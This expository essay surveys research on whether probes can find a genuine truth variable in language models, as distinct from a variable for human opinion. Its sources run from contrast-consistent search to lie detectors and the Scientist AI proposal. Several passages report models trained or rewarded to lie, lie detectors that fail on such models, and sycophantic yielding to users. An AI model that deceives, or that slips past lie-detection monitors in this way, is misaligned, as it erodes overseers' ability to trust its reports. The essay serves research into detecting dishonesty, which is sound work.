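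The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". A probe that outputs 1 for every false statement and 0 for every true one also has a loss of zero. This is the same label-swapping ambiguity as in latent class models. Burns and colleagues compared both readings with the right answers and reported the more accurate one. They also suggested a way to identify the false group without labels. If the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, the claim that both are true must be false, so the group the probe puts that claim in is the false one. But people would also reject that claim, so this method can't show whether the groups represent truth or opinion.

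CCS answered an average of 71.2% of questions correctly across ten datasets and five models. The models' own answers, adjusted so that each answer was equally common, were right 67.2% of the time, and probes trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%. All five models are very small by today's standards.

CCS also stayed accurate when the researchers put absurd answers before the questions, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe was therefore not just reproducing the model's output. However, a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect, so the absurd ones may have confused the model without leading it to imitate falsehoods.

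### Why any yes/no feature fits

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss doesn't single out truth. Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. Construct a probe that outputs h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text. Its loss is

(h − (1 − (1 − h)))² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 + 0

The first term is zero because 1 − (1 − h) equals h, and the second is zero because either h or 1 − h is 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss and gives the same answers as h. For 1,000 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such rules, including T, H and a list of coin flips. So the residual ambiguity includes every way of labelling the questions, and more unlabelled pairs would not reduce it.

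A second theorem covers probes with imperfect loss. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the desired answer, one replaces each output with 1 minus that output. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and both pairs have sums that differ from 1 by 0.1. The loss stays the same if one first corrects it to treat high and low outputs alike.

These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe can express them. In practice, the result depends on which features are prominent in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS implicitly assumes that knowledge is the most prominent difference remaining once the effect of the last word is removed.

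Farquhar and colleagues tested this assumption on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, by asking whether film reviews were positive. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Two simpler methods, principal component analysis and clustering, sorted the prompts by the added word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, some perfectly. Both texts in a pair contain the same added word, yet the probe must give them opposite outputs. A linear probe can't combine the word with the answer itself, so the activations it used must already have combined them.

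Another experiment more closely resembled the problem of T and H. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her opinion of the review, randomly chosen as positive or negative. In the world of this prompt, Alice's opinion is what people would say. The unsupervised methods predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice.

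In a third experiment, the prompt implied Alice's opinion through examples instead of stating it. Alice disliked capitalism, so in the examples she misclassified texts about companies, but she classified all other texts correctly. Almost half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answer about companies, and the rest gave the right one, although all the probes were trained on the same data with the same loss and differed only in their random starting values.

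Farquhar and colleagues doubt that more rules of logic would solve the problem, because a person's beliefs can be perfectly coherent and still false. But more rules could exclude some versions of H. Suppose that a third of people accept claims A and B, a third accept only A, and a third accept only B. A majority then accepts A and a majority accepts B, but only a third accept "A and B". Truth values can't follow this pattern, because "A and B" is true whenever A and B are both true. A rule about combined claims could therefore distinguish truth from majority opinion here, but it couldn't distinguish truth from the beliefs of a single coherent expert.

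*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested CCS on simple statements and their negations, using a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. The probes achieved a low loss but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. The minimum is 50% because the researcher picks the better of the two readings. In two of the three layers tested, the average output was at least 0.96 for statements without a negation and below 0.04 for those with one. The probes had mostly learned to recognize negation, which the subtraction of averages should have hidden.

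Stronger assumptions can make an unlabelled search work. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues group a model's inputs by the kind of response it gives, and assume that, for each concept, changing that concept alone can switch the model from one kind of response to another. They prove that one can then recover the concepts up to order and scale. In a simulation with two concepts and linear mixing, the recovered variables had an average correlation of 0.99 with the true ones, compared with 0.76 or less for methods without this assumption. They did not study truth. Recovering T this way would require a model whose behaviour sometimes changes with T while H stays fixed, which never happens in a model that acts as a human simulator.

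### Labelled probes

Training a probe on labelled statements solves the problem of arbitrary features, but more than one feature can fit the same labels. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on true and false statements about several subjects, then tested them on scientific facts. The probes were right 81% to 83% of the time on the original facts, but only 37% to 41% of the time on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", as one would expect if negation usually didn't change their output. Adding the original facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to between 53% and 60%.

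They also explain why better training sets may not be enough. Researchers can only label claims whose truth they are sure of, and people usually agree on those claims. A probe could therefore represent "true and commonly believed" or "accepted by the scientific community" and still do very well on every available test.

More capable models seem to have less trouble with negation. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested models with up to 70 billion parameters and found that in the more capable ones, probes trained on simple statements also work on logical transformations of those statements and on question answering. The researchers warn that their probes may not measure truth, since models learn largely by imitating human text.

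A probe trained on correct labels may also read out a model's own estimate of the truth. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) suggests this is one reason such probes are often less accurate on answers the model wrote itself. The readout predicted whether a model would take back a wrong answer, so it is relevant to honesty even when it is inaccurate, though whether it amounts to a belief is a separate question. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that some statements are neither true nor false, and a probe with only two classes may confidently label them as one or the other.

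### Two personas in one model

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* tests whether a probe can recover the right answer while a model writes a wrong one. The experiments used 96 models, eight for each of 12 tasks, trained to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and make systematic errors if it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, the error for "Bob" was to accept sums whose first digit is one too high, such as 32 + 45 = 87.

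The researchers fitted probes to Alice's answers on the easiest quarter of the questions, then tested them on the hardest quarter with Bob's name in the prompt. They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true item above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best method, a labelled probe that used the activations for both possible answers, scored 0.79. A probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts scored 0.87, and one trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts scored 0.53. The best method recovered about 75% of the difference between those two scores, and 89% when the test questions were not harder than those in training.

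CCS recovered 54% of the difference when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when trained on all the prompts, although using unlabelled data from every context was meant to be its advantage.

In the middle layers, labelled probes usually tracked the correct answer when Bob's name appeared, but in later layers they sometimes tracked the model's output instead. The researchers chose the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as the best one on data like its training data, so they didn't need Bob's answers to make the choice.

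These models' activations contained the right answer while the models wrote a wrong one, so they did not represent only the current persona's verdict. But the experiment distinguishes truth only from the opinion of one unreliable speaker. Anyone who can add would agree with Alice, so a variable for what a competent person would say could produce the same results as a variable for truth.

### When two labels coincide

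On Alice's prompts, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so training a probe on those prompts didn't determine which of the two it would follow on Bob's. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls such complete agreement between two labels "perfect aliasing" and measures its effect in a simple game. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The two labels are this bit and the answer the model should give, which is the same bit for an ally and the opposite bit for a rival.

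Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game, and the model answered falsely in every rival test trial. A truth probe fitted only on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on the rival trials, so it ranked them almost perfectly backwards. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. The true bit was therefore still there, and the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth or no longer represented it. If the ally-fitted probe were scored as a detector of the prescribed answer on the rival trials, it would get 1 − 0.006 = 0.994.

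The labelled rival trials remove the ambiguity between the truth and the prescribed answer, but other ambiguities remain. The successful probe had about twice as many training examples, which may explain part of its advantage. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may simply read a copy of it. In the earlier causal graph, the prompt's statement is a report, and the experiment can't distinguish what is true from what the prompt states.

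Probes that fit the same kind of data equally well can disagree on other data. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes fitted on different versions of the prompt. Both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. Anyone who refits a probe for each condition may mistake such a difference for a change in the model. Reusing one probe can also mislead. When Slocum and colleagues applied their truth probes to a new format, the probes classified the implanted falsehoods as true, but often did so even for the original model, which had not been trained on the false documents.

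### Likelihood, personas and obedience

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) report the strongest positive result on recent models in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They collected 8,916 answers from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered about 1,500 factual questions twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once in a role such as a flat-earther, a party member from Orwell's *1984* or a medieval physician. In a stricter version of the test, both answers appear after the persona's prompt, so a probe can't succeed by recognizing which prompt the model received. Many of the eight earlier probes they tried failed, especially in the stricter version.

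To find out what the probes were measuring, the researchers built three more tests. In each one, a rival explanation predicts different results from those expected if the probes were tracking truth.

| Rival explanation | How the test opposes it to truth |
|---|---|
| The probe measures how likely an answer is | Earlier questions in the prompt have wrong answers, and a stated scoring rule rewards them, so the model is more likely to continue with a wrong answer |
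| The probe measures what the persona believes | The prompt gives the persona a private false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to express it |
| The probe measures whether an answer follows instructions | The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to compare "(13)" with "[11]" |

Each of the eight earlier probes failed at least one of the three tests. A new linear probe passed all three and did best overall at separating true from false answers under the personas. Its training data combined elementary facts with answers that conflict with instructions. This result supports the identifiability argument, since that combination removed an accidental agreement between truth and obedience.

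For these models and questions, the new probe therefore measures something other than likelihood, obedience or the persona's belief. It also doesn't follow the once-respectable beliefs of personas such as a Ptolemaic astronomer or a phlogiston chemist. But von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question that the ordinary assistant answered wrongly, and their labels reflect current knowledge. On the remaining questions, the truth, the assistant's usual answer and educated opinion today are the same, so the test can't show which of them the probe measures.

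*Did you lie?* (2026) compares four lie detectors, one of which asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads its activations at the yes-or-no answer. On a set of varied deceptions, this detector had a median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82. Detectors tended to do better on more capable models when a prompt had asked for the lie. The researchers then trained 13 models to lie and checked their written reasoning for evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said. The paper reports that every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models.

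A model trained to lie doesn't need a prompt that asks for falsehoods, so a detector can't use that prompt as a clue. The drop could mean that the detectors had relied on this clue, or that the training changed the activations so much that the old probes no longer fit. As Jayabahu's game shows, a failed probe does not prove that a model has lost the information, but someone who relies on the probe could miss the lie.

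### The user's opinion and other people's beliefs

The opinion that competes with the truth is often the user's. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes a truth probe for Qwen2.5-7B that researchers fitted to the first turn of a conversation and left unchanged when the user spoke again. The probe's output moved with the answer the model ended up with. Some movement is reasonable, because a user's objection can be evidence. But if a user talks the model out of a correct answer, a probe that moves with the answer can't be used to detect the error.

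Other work suggests that models represent yielding to a user separately from truth. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) found a direction that separates cases where a model gives up a correct answer from those where it keeps it. This direction overlaps little with known "truthful" directions. The degree of overlap is weak evidence on its own, because equivalent models can have different angles between the same two readouts. Experiments that change the activations are more informative. Genadi and colleagues influenced the behaviour most effectively by intervening on a small number of attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports experiments that replaced an individual head's output with its output from another run. Some heads in earlier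 layers carried the user's opinion, and others in later layers retrieved the answer.

Stories about false beliefs offer a cleaner comparison, because the narrator states the facts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a 2024 study of two models with 7 billion parameters. Separate linear probes could read out a character's belief and the facts. The readout of the facts was fairly stable, but the readout of the belief shifted when the prompt changed in irrelevant ways. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports both kinds of readout in models that also process images. So a model can represent a fact and somebody's false belief about it at the same time, at least when the text provides both.

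However, the model may not store the belief itself. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) reports that some attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. These heads responded similarly to false beliefs and to outdated photographs, which involve no beliefs. A model could store the facts and a mismatch signal, then work out the belief from the two. This resembles the earlier recoding of T and H as T and A, where A is "yes" if people are right. The paper leaves open whether the model also has mechanisms specific to beliefs.

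One character's mistake is very different from an error that nearly everyone shares. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a model distinguishes truth from general opinion. It trains a probe to separate claims that people of a past era believed from claims they would have rejected, and finds that the probe's direction is nearly at right angles to that of a truth probe. This suggests that the model represents past opinion separately, though the same caution about angles applies. As the paper acknowledges, the truth probe may track coherence or likelihood. It could also track present opinion, which agrees with the labels.

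A stricter test would use claims that informed people get wrong today, such as mistaken predictions about sealed trial results, and score the probe once the answers are known. But a model trained only on people's opinions would probably repeat their mistakes in its best estimate of T, so its training data would also have to include measurements that contradict the prevailing view.

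## When an internal variable means "true"

Researchers can recover a variable exactly from a language model and still not know what it represents. Similarly, an unlabelled dial on a sealed tank of gas might measure temperature or pressure, since both rise when the gas gets hotter. Reading the dial more precisely wouldn't settle which.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) discusses three criteria that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed for representations of grammar. These criteria also help in deciding whether an internal variable means "true".

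The activations must carry information about the property, which is a weak condition. Activations that only record the text of a multiplication carry information about whether the stated product is right, because a powerful enough probe could do the multiplication itself.

The model must also use the activations to produce its output. The human simulator fails this condition because the predictor's activations contain information about tampering that the reporter ignores.

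Finally, the activations must be capable of misrepresenting the property. Herrmann and Levinstein consider this requirement redundant for truth, because any representation of truth could assign a claim the wrong value. But what counts as a mistake differs between T and H. If a model trained on texts from 1950 has a variable that is "yes" for "human cells have 48 chromosomes", the variable is mistaken only if it stands for truth, not opinion. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) acknowledges that activations can seem to meet all three criteria even when it is unclear what they represent in the world.

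### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a representation is enough like a belief to be called one. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

| Standard | What it requires | Does it exclude a variable for H? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The variable is right about settled claims that the model should know | No, because people are right about those claims too |
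| Coherence | It obeys logic and probability, and doesn't change when someone rephrases a claim | It excludes some majority opinions, but not a consistent set of opinions |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading it works for every subject | No |
| Use | The model relies on it as one relies on a belief | Only in tasks where acting on common opinion leads to failure |

The case for accuracy is that true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this standard to Donald Davidson's principle of charity. Someone interpreting an unknown language must first assume that its speakers are right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. For a language model, this means testing claims that nobody disputes and leaving out claims about free will or string theory. A variable for H passes such a test as easily as one for T, as with labelled probes.

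Herrmann and Levinstein list "believed by most Westerners" among the properties that satisfy coherence. Strictly, majority belief can fail this standard, as in the earlier example of claims A and B. It also fails for the claims that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even and that it is odd. Exactly one is true, but most people believe neither, so a variable for majority belief would be "no" for both. A tester could detect this without knowing which claim is true. But this test wouldn't exclude a variable for the share of people who would guess each claim if they had to choose, since the two shares add up to 1.

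Uniformity would let researchers read a model's beliefs on subjects for which they have no labels. Herrmann and Levinstein mention weak evidence against it from a 2023 study, in which the truth direction for statements about cities differed from the direction for their negations. But a variable that tracks what people would say could also be uniform. If researchers mistook that variable for truth when they tested it on cities, they would repeat the mistake on every other subject.

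To test whether a model uses the variable, researchers can edit it and see how the model's behavior changes. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a person is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using the variable. But people are right about umbrellas, so a model that relied on H would respond the same way.

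Distinguishing a variable for truth (T) from one for opinion (H) requires a task that a model will fail if it relies on popular errors. Suppose a model has learned from 1950s textbooks and thousands of microscope images, and researchers ask it to predict both the chromosome count in the next textbook and the count visible in a new image. Editing H should change only the textbook prediction, while editing T should change the image prediction.

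Testing what a representation means by changing it is harder for belief than for grammar. If researchers change a model's representation of the word "people" from plural to singular, the next word should change from "are" to "is". But the effect that changing a belief should have depends on what else the model is doing. For example, a model trying to deceive its users also benefits from true beliefs, but it uses them differently from an honest one.

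### Cheap reinterpretation

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that there are far too many ways to match words with things. His argument relies on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1930. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Model-Theoretic Argument and the Completeness Theorem* explains that this theorem implies that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic (the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not") has a model. A model is a collection of objects, together with an interpretation of the words, that makes all the sentences true.

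According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, this presents a dilemma for anyone who thinks truth consists in a match between words and a mind-independent world. They must either accept that what words refer to is massively indeterminate, or hold that even an ideal theory could be false because the interpretation that makes it true is not the intended one.

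A reporter that translates a predictor's activations into English has the same freedom. Suppose a teacher has labelled 1,000 scenes "safe" or "not safe", and the activations are different in each scene. Then the activations can be divided into two groups that match the labels, whatever the labels are. If "the diamond is safe" is interpreted to mean that the activations belong to the group labelled "safe", all the teacher's answers are true. For a new scene, a reporter could predict the teacher's answer and then construct an interpretation that makes it true. The answer would be a faithful translation of the predictor's state under that interpretation, but the interpretation would be useless.

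Some wrong dictionaries are harmless. Suppose there is also an egg, and a reporter takes "diamond" to refer to the egg and "egg" to refer to the diamond. Suppose it also takes "is in the vault" to apply to the egg when the diamond is in the vault, and to the diamond when the egg is in the vault. "The diamond is in the vault" is then true in exactly the same scenes as under the correct dictionary. If the reporter reinterprets every other phrase in the same way, no yes/no answer changes.

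The problem is worse if "diamond" comes to mean "diamond or convincing fake". This changes the answer only in scenes with a fake, where it now matches the deceived teacher's answer, so H counts as truth under this definition.

### Ways to restrict the interpretation

One could require the interpretation to be simple. This would exclude a dictionary that lists 1,000 scenes one by one, because it is long and doesn't cover any others. But "diamond or convincing fake" is short and covers new scenes, so requiring simplicity excludes arbitrary groupings more easily than it excludes H. Christiano and colleagues had already argued that the correct translation might be more complicated than a model of a person.

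The philosopher David Lewis replied to Putnam that some classes of things are more natural than others, because their members really resemble one another, and that words refer to natural classes where possible. Diamonds share a crystal structure, whereas diamonds and fakes together share little besides their effect on observers, so Lewis's view favours the right meaning of "diamond". It is less clear that his view favours truth over opinion, because "biologists accept this claim" also describes a real pattern, with regular causes and effects. In a collection of textbooks, that pattern may be more regular than truth.

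Many philosophers instead hold that reference depends partly on causes. The encyclopedia illustrates this view with Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the stuff its inhabitants call "water" is XYZ rather than H₂O. The word refers to different substances on the two planets, even though speakers on both would describe water the same way. A word's history also matters. For example, "Neptune" refers to a particular planet partly because astronomers gave it that name and others passed the name on. Researchers could similarly trace a variable's history by recording when it first appears during training and which data led to it.

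But a causal link to the world is not enough to make a variable mean "true". *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that language models have an indirect link through their training data, but that this doesn't guarantee that their representations are grounded in the things the words refer to. In the graph T → H → R1, R2, R3, truth (T) and opinion (H) both cause the reports, so researchers would have to find out which one the variable follows when they differ.

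Putnam answered the causal view by arguing that the sentence "reference depends on causes" is just more theory, which someone can reinterpret like any other sentence. His critics reply that the causes themselves fix reference, whatever anyone says about them. This reply seems convincing for a neural network. If researchers replace the diamond with a fake and watch whether an activation changes, the result doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the word "cause".

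*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* tries to close the remaining gap with the "no miracles" argument, which philosophers use to defend belief in unobservable things such as electrons. According to this argument, a theory's success would be a miracle if the things it describes did not exist. This may support the claim that some real feature of a model explains its answers. But if people are right about all the claims tested, an explanation based on H succeeds as well as one based on T, and neither success would be a miracle.

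### Fitting any algorithm to a network

Putnam's problem has a close counterpart in research on neural networks. Researchers use causal abstraction to test whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. They choose an alignment map, a function that converts activations into the algorithm's internal variables, and then test it with interventions.

For example, suppose a network receives two pairs of items and must answer "yes" if the items match in both pairs or in neither. The proposed algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. For the input A, A, B, C, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no". The researcher then replaces the part of the activations that supposedly represents "the first pair matches" with the corresponding part from a run in which the first pair didn't match. Under the algorithm, neither pair now counts as matching, so the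 answer should change to "yes". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such predictions that are correct.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test becomes uninformative if the alignment map can be any invertible function of each layer's activations. Under their assumptions, such a map can match any algorithm that solves a task to any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that every layer has activations that would lead to each possible output. The network also needs enough neurons to accommodate the algorithm's steps in the right order.

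The proof works because a powerful map can run the algorithm itself. The activations reveal the network's input, so the map can calculate any variable that depends on that input. After an intervention, the map can produce activations that lead to the required output.

An algorithm can always give the human answer (H) by working out whether the claim is true (T) and whether people are right about it (A), then answering "yes" if T and A have the same value and "no" otherwise. If the theorem's assumptions hold, an unrestricted map can therefore "find" a truth variable in a network that only simulates human answers, and interventions on that variable will have the predicted effects.

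Sutter and colleagues also showed that researchers can learn such maps in practice. They used a small three-layer network for the matching task. Linear maps became much less accurate in the third layer, but nonlinear maps were nearly perfect in every layer, so the drop doesn't show that the information was missing. The most complex map reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

They then tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet nonlinear maps perfectly matched an algorithm for the task to randomly initialized models of every size. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only for the fully trained large model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with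 the model's performance.

Allowing only linear maps therefore makes the test more informative, but Sutter and colleagues have no general justification for the restriction, and other work has found information that networks encode nonlinearly. Another safeguard is to test the map on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on some names and tested it on others, it failed. A map for truth could similarly be fitted on some topics and tested on others, but the new topics must include false claims that many people believe.

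### Many explanations of one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual tests single out one explanation of a network. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute "exclusive or", which is "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is "yes". There are several ways to compute this. One is to check that at least one input is "yes" and that they are not both "yes". Another is to check whether the first input is "yes" and the second is "no", or the reverse.

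The network was small enough for the researchers to search all its circuits, the parts of the network that might produce its behaviour on their own. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. Each had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logical operations. The researchers also started from two proposed algorithms and searched the network for places that matched them. They found perfect matches for both, 159 in total.

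Larger networks allowed more explanations, with the median number of circuit interpretations rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding tasks beyond about four made little further difference. In the final layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits. They caution that large language models may behave differently from these small networks.

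Some of these explanations may differ only in form. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a criterion for when two interpretations are equivalent and relates it to the similarity of networks' representations. Méloux and colleagues also discuss the view that an explanation need only help people predict and control a network. They compare having several such explanations to having both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. That kind of ambiguity is harmless, but "the network reports truth" and "the network reports opinion" make different predictions when people are wrong, so developers can't treat them as two versions of one explanation.

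### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when the freedom to choose an interpretation disappears, so that two systems with different concepts must still share a variable. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice wants to be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is.

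The answer depends on two properties. A variable is a mediator if X₁ and X₂ are independent once its value is known, so it accounts for everything they have in common. It is redundant if X₁ and X₂ each determine its value on their own. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both properties a natural latent. The temperature of a gas is approximately a natural latent, because measurements of any sizeable region reveal it and, once it is known, the detailed states of distant regions are independent.

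They prove that any mediator determines any redundant variable. X₁ and X₂ each contain the redundant variable's value, so a mediator, which accounts for all the information they share, must contain it too. So if Alice's variable is a natural latent and Bob's is a mediator, hers is a function of his.

No weaker condition would give Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her variable must be a function of X₂ too.

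Whether T or H is a natural latent depends on the observations. Take a single claim, with many reports that copy H and many measurements that copy T, all with independent errors:

| X₁ and X₂ | Is H a natural latent? | Is T a natural latent? |
|---|---|---|
| Two large batches of reports | Yes | No |
| Two large batches of measurements | No | Yes |
| A batch of reports and a batch of measurements | No | No |

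With two batches of reports, the majority in either batch almost certainly reveals H, and H explains why the batches agree. Neither is true of T, as the earlier calculations with reports alone showed. The theorem therefore guarantees that two systems share H, which is opinion, but not that they share T.

In the mixed case, T and H are both mediators, because knowing either makes the reports and the measurements independent. Neither is redundant, since the reports don't determine T and the measurements don't determine H. Alice could explain the data with T and Bob with H, and neither could calculate the other's variable from their own.

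The theorems also hold approximately, with errors measured in bits (the outcome of a fair coin flip has 1 bit of uncertainty). In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails was more common, then does the same again. The two results usually agree, and knowing one leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other. For truth, a small average error can be misleading. If people are wrong about one claim in 1,000, knowing H leaves only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about T. By this measure the two are almost the same variable, even though they differ on the claims for which the distinction matters.

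Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee also covers only what information Bob's latent variable contains. The variable could be a complete record of the measurements that determines T without any part representing T separately. Wentworth and Lorell expect, but haven't proved, that systems with limited capacity will represent natural latents, because these are the most compact summaries of what different observations share. If they are right, a model that mostly has to predict reports will tend to represent H, and one that also has to predict many independent measurements will tend to represent T as well.

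### Concepts that match no human sentence

A model may also draw distinctions that people don't. Suppose a vault holds a piece of jadeite in 1763, a century before chemists discovered that the word "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Some process then turns the piece into nephrite. If the owner asks whether the jade is still in the vault, the direct translator and the human simulator both output "yes", which is true by the standards of 1763. But if only jadeite has the properties the owner needs, that answer leaves out what matters most, and no method of separating T from H would reveal the problem.

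A more careful reporter could consider how people might later make the word more precise. The answer would be no if "jade" came to mean only jadeite, and yes if it meant either mineral. The reporter could then warn the owner that the answer depends on a distinction the owner has no words for. It shouldn't adopt a more precise meaning without explanation, because the owner would still understand the answer in the old sense.

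It would also have to decide which distinctions deserve a warning. Reversing left and right in every molecule of a dog would produce an animal that looked healthy but couldn't live on ordinary food, while doing the same to a diamond would make no difference to its owner. Why one change matters and the other doesn't can't be learned from labels such as "healthy" and "in the vault", because it depends on what people want from dogs and diamonds.

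Wentworth and Lorell suggest that two agents could communicate by using words for natural latents. A chemist could identify the mineral from either of two chips of the same stone, so the type of mineral is a natural latent over the results of chemical tests. The owner in 1763 made no predictions about such tests, so the theorem doesn't apply. The owner would have to learn about the tests before the two sides could agree on a new word.

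Until there is a word for the model's concept, people have no sentence about it to accept or reject, so the human-answer variable has no value for it. Nor can we check a probe trained on labelled sentences on that concept. The Scientist AI proposal instead starts by attaching a sentence to each variable, and relies on the reuse of words across sentences to fix what the variable means.

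## Recording claims and facts in different forms: the Scientist AI proposal

Developers could try to build a truth variable into a model instead of searching for one in a finished model. The Scientist AI proposal would do this by storing "A textbook stated that human cells have 48 chromosomes" and "Human cells have 48 chromosomes" as two different statements, each with its own truth value. LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in 2025, is developing the system. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out the case for it in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

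The main component, the Predictor, receives a statement and outputs the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* uses the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the output might be 0.05. A language model also calculates probabilities, but of which words come next, so a popular falsehood can receive a high probability.

### One claim in the pipeline

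Every valid statement has a yes/no variable, called its statement-variable, which is "yes" if the statement is true. "Hello!" is not a valid statement because it asserts nothing, but "Yoshua uttered 'Hello!'" is.

Before training, a process called contextualization turns the raw sources into valid statements and marks each record as one of two kinds. A factual observation records a direct measurement, the output of an executed computation, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named source said something at a certain time and place, but leaves open whether the statement is true. Most sources become communication acts. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) put even the claims in scientific papers in this category.

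A sentence from a 1950 textbook would become "Textbook A stated in 1950 that human cells have 48 chromosomes". Tjio and Levan's 1956 paper would enter the dataset in the same form, as a report that the number is 46. A photograph of a cell's chromosomes could count as a factual observation if the record contains what the camera captured and not somebody's count.

The Predictor then has to explain these records. Another network, the Explainer, proposes statements that might help, and the Predictor estimates the probability of each. Under Requirement 4.6, whenever a source asserts x, the proposals must include "x is true". For the textbook, they must include "Human cells have 48 chromosomes", and they might also include "Most biologists in 1950 believe that the number is 48" or "The author copied the number from an older book". Training adjusts the probabilities of all these latent statements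 so that together they account for the record. The Predictor is thus trained on factual statements even where no record establishes whether they are true. Bengio explained in the talk that the requirement compensates for how few records are certain enough to count as factual observations.

After training, a user can ask about the human-answer variable H by asking what a biologist in 1950 would say about how many chromosomes human cells have. The user can also ask for the probability of "Human cells have 48 chromosomes", which is meant to be a question about the truth variable T.

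The target of training is a Bayesian posterior. It starts from a prior P₀ over causal models, which are programs that specify how each variable depends on others, and updates on the dataset Dₙ:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if its answers approximate this posterior and don't depend on the effects they will have. An honest answer in this sense can still be false, because the data may be insufficient or the prior may be poor.

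In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) imagine an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". A language model trained on it would learn to repeat the claim, whereas in contextualized data each repetition is mainly evidence about the people who make it. But the Predictor still has to learn whether a thousand such posts count as independent observations of the Earth or as copies of one belief, because the form of the records doesn't determine this.

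### What the case for accuracy assumes

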